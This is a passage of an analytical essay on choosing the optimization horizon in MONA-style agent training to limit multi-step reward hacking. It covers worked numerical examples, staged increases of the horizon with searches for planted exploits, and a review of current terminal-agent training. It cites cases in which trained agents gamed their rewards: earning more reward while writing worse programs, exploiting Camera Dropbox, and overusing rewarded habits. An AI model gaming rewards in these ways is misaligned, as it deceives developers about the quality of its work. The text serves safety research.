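The best horizon is k = 16 at H = 20, k = 4 at H = 100 and k = 1 at H = 500. Raising k is worthwhile as long as the added benefit exceeds H times the added probability. Raising it from 8 to 16 adds 5 to the benefit and 0.2 to the probability, so it is worthwhile only if H is below 25. Above H = 800, even k = 1 has a negative value, and the developer would do better not to train the agent in this environment.

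In these terms, the advice that current systems don't need MONA amounts to claiming that H is small. The exception for failures a developer can't tolerate corresponds to the last column.

Suppose the agent learns to fit exploits into half as many steps. An exploit that needed a horizon of 8 now needs 4, so the new probability at each k is the old one at 2k. At H = 100, the values for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 become 30, 40, 35 and 25. At k = 16 the value is at most 30, because the probability can't be lower than at k = 8. The best horizon therefore falls from 4 to 2, and a developer who stays at 4 gets 35 instead of the 55 they expected.

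This assumes that only exploits get shorter. If honest work also takes half as many steps, the benefit at each k also becomes the old benefit at 2k. The best horizon is still 2, but its value is 55, the same as before, because two large steps now do what four small ones did. Step size and horizon should therefore be chosen together.

### How much a longer horizon helps

In the example, the benefit rises quickly at first and then levels off. Little is known about whether real tasks behave this way, though one related result suggests they might. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) varied how much of a long task's record the training covered, and found that reliability improved up to an intermediate length and then leveled off. The length of the record covered isn't the optimization horizon, so the result is only an analogy.

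When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised experts. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because a human overseer wouldn't have foreseen its value. Filan is less sure, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Some opening moves that programs discovered did look bad to people, but Filan says that looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200, often reveals their point.

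If he is right, a horizon of ten moves plus approval from a good player could provide much of the benefit. Filan proposed testing this by training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's estimate of each position, to see how far the program would surpass the amateur. Lindner expected that it could become significantly superhuman, because people can judge moves they would never have thought of.

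The benefit also depends on how good the approval is. With poor approval, a short horizon may teach the agent almost nothing, as the learned overseers in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* may illustrate. Good approval is expensive, and Lindner thinks it probably costs more than a shorter horizon saves in computation. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey that detailed feedback on each step helps, but that no agent developer can afford to annotate every task this way. A developer should subtract the cost of approval from B(k) at short horizons.

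Observed reward is a bad measure of B(k) because it includes whatever the agent gains by cheating. In the test-writing task, the agent trained with ordinary RL earned more reward than the one trained with MONA but wrote worse programs. A developer who measured benefit by reward would have counted the exploit as a reason to choose the longer horizon. Hidden tests of the finished work are a better measure.

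### What the rule leaves out

F(k) is a guess. The methods for estimating it give at best an upper bound on how common short exploits are among the exploits a particular search tends to find. Doubling every value of F has the same effect as doubling H, at least while the probabilities stay below 1. At H = 100, doubling F lowers the best horizon from 4 to 2.

Developers also have to guess H, and the rule uses only its average. Suppose a developer believes there is a 99% chance that H is 20 and a 1% chance that it is 40,000. The average is about 420, so the rule's best horizon is 1, even though 16 would almost certainly turn out better. Two developers who disagree only about this 1% chance could choose horizons at opposite ends of the table.

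Using a single H also assumes that all exploits are equally harmful. Lindner told Filan that he expects multi-step exploits to be more severe than single-step ones. At H = 100, raising k from 2 to 4 adds 15 to the benefit and 10 to the expected harm. If the exploits that need three or four steps do twice as much harm, the change adds 20 to the expected harm, and the developer should keep k at 2.

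The rule fails when the training data contains thousands of tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 has an undetected exploit that needs only one step. In a set of 15,000 tasks, about 15 will have one, so F is almost exactly 1 at every horizon. The expected harm then no longer depends on k, and the rule always selects the longest horizon, however large H is. With many tasks, it makes more sense to count the tasks whose exploits training could find at each k, and to assign a harm to each.

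That an exploit exists also doesn't determine how often the agent will use it. If training has only a one-in-ten chance of picking up an existing exploit, the expected harm at H = 100 is the same as at H = 10, and the best horizon is 16 instead of 4. A longer horizon can also make the agent use a known exploit more often. In Camera Dropbox, F was already 1 when the agent learned the exploit from the first few starting positions, but the harm kept rising as the agent learned it from more of them.

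All these quantities change as the agent improves. Rogero finds that more capable models exploit rewards in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they do so more often. A more capable agent could need a lower k even if it cheats no more often, because it may find shorter exploits or do more harm with them.

### Raising k in stages

Although the numbers are uncertain, the rule suggests that a developer should first settle what counts as a step. If an action can be a script, the developer needs to limit how many tool calls it can make, how long it can run and whether it can start other agents. Otherwise k = 4 could mean four short commands one week and four programs with hundreds of calls the next.

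The next step is to train at a low horizon, such as k = 1 with approval, and measure the results on hidden tests. If they are good enough, there is no reason to raise k. Starting low also avoids teaching the model long exploits that it might keep even if the developer later shortens the horizon, since training corrects rare habits only slowly.

Before raising k, the developer should search for exploits that the new horizon would reward but the old one wouldn't. Going from 4 to 8 in the example adds 10 to the benefit. At H = 100, the move is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that it brings a new exploit within reach is below 10%. Suppose the developer initially puts this chance at 20%, then runs a search that detects a share s of planted exploits of this length. If the search finds no natural ones, the chance that one exists falls to

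$$\frac{0.2\,(1-s)}{0.2\,(1-s) + 0.8}$$

Suppose a developer using k = 4 thinks there is a 20% chance that a longer horizon would let the model learn an exploit, and will raise k only if a search brings that chance down to 10% or less. Let s be the probability that the search detects such an exploit if it exists, estimated by planting exploits and counting how many the search finds. If the search finds no natural exploits and s = 0.8, the chance falls to 4.8%, and the developer can raise k. If s = 0.5, it falls only to 11.1%, so k should stay at 4. The search has to detect at least 56% of such exploits to justify the longer horizon. This calculation assumes that natural exploits are as easy to find as planted ones, and the developer should use a lower s if they are harder to find.

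If the search finds an exploit, the developer should fix the environment and search again, since one exploit can hide others. The benchmark of Desai and colleagues suggests that this can work. Its developers had searched and repaired it this way, and although agents then attempted an exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted one on ten of them, no exploit earned any reward. But those agents weren't training on the benchmark, and thousands of training attempts might have uncovered an exploit that five runs per combination and task did not.

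If reward rises suddenly during training at the new horizon, as it did in the gridworld, without a similar rise on the hidden tests, the model may have learned an exploit. The developer should keep a copy of the model from before the horizon change and return to it if this happens, because lowering k alone may not remove the exploit.

A developer needs a new assessment, even if k stays the same, after changing the tools or scaffold, adding memory that lasts between tasks, or switching to a more capable starting model. Any of these changes can shorten an exploit, and a search that used the old tools can't rule out exploits that need the new ones. A developer who can't repeat the search in time can use a lower k until the search is done.

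### What developers do now

Much current training of agents goes in the other direction. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to work in a Linux terminal, with more than 300 tool calls in the longest tasks. Each task has a program that checks the finished work, and the reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20.

The paper calls this a dense process reward, but "dense" refers to the many possible scores and not to when they arrive. The agent gets a single reward at the very end. Training uses no discounting and sets λ = 1 in the rule for passing credit back. The value estimates for the steps in between then cancel out, and the weight on each action is

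$$A_t = R - V(s_t)$$

where R is the final reward and V(s_t) is the reward that the value function predicted before the action. The first command gets credit for the final score just as the last one does, so k is the length of the whole episode.

RL raised the model's solve rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 49.4% to 64.0%, which helps explain why developers accept such a long horizon. But this gain reflects the whole training recipe, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain with a horizon of 10 or 50 steps.

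Yang and colleagues try to prevent exploits mainly by removing tasks that an agent could game. A language model reviewed the tasks and rejected those with leaked tests, shortcuts to the solution, or checks too weak to confirm that the agent had reached the goal. It also rejected tasks with hidden requirements. One pass accepted 5,902 tasks, rejected 5,847 and marked 3,251 as borderline. The team then repaired the instructions of 6,875 tasks and had them reviewed again.

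This review can remove exploits of any length, including single-step ones, which no choice of horizon can remove. But it works only for weaknesses that the reviewing model detects. If it misses one, training with a full horizon rewards every step of the setup. A bounded horizon can block exploits that nobody has detected, but only if they take longer than the horizon to set up, so the two methods could work well together.

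The team also tracked how many turns the agent took, because rewarding each passed check can encourage it to keep going for too long. They had seen runaway growth in experiments with a smaller model. In the main run, the average rose from about 10 turns to about 21 and then levelled off. With k = 16, the horizon would have been longer than the average episode at the start of such a run, but would have covered about three quarters of it by the end.

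A shorter horizon would require a different reward. In a 300-turn episode with k = 16, the first 284 turns would get no credit. Since the checks report their results separately, the developer could run them after every turn and reward each newly passed check immediately. This would take many more runs of the checking program, and an agent that fooled a check would be rewarded at once. Approval for each turn would avoid this problem but would need a reliable overseer.

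*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes part of the problem in long tasks to rewarding only the outcome, and describes dense process supervision, or more feedback on individual steps, as a main remedy. But Lindner told Filan that the meaning of "process supervision" has changed. Some researchers once used it for what he now calls MONA. Today it usually means rewarding each step but still optimizing the sum of those rewards, which adds information without shortening the horizon.

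Feedback on individual steps can also fail by itself. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that was trained to edit videos and rewarded for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on its work. After about 30 training updates, this reward kept rising while the quality of the results fell. The researchers suggest that the model overused these habits and ran out of turns for the task itself. A horizon of one step wouldn't have prevented this, because each unnecessary inspection earns its reward immediately.

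The researchers solved the problem by reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 and training only on the outcome after that. The average score on three of the task types was 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 from training on the outcome alone. A developer with a short horizon can't do this, because most steps would earn nothing without feedback on them. The developer would have to improve the approval instead, for example by scoring an inspection lower when the agent has already seen the footage.
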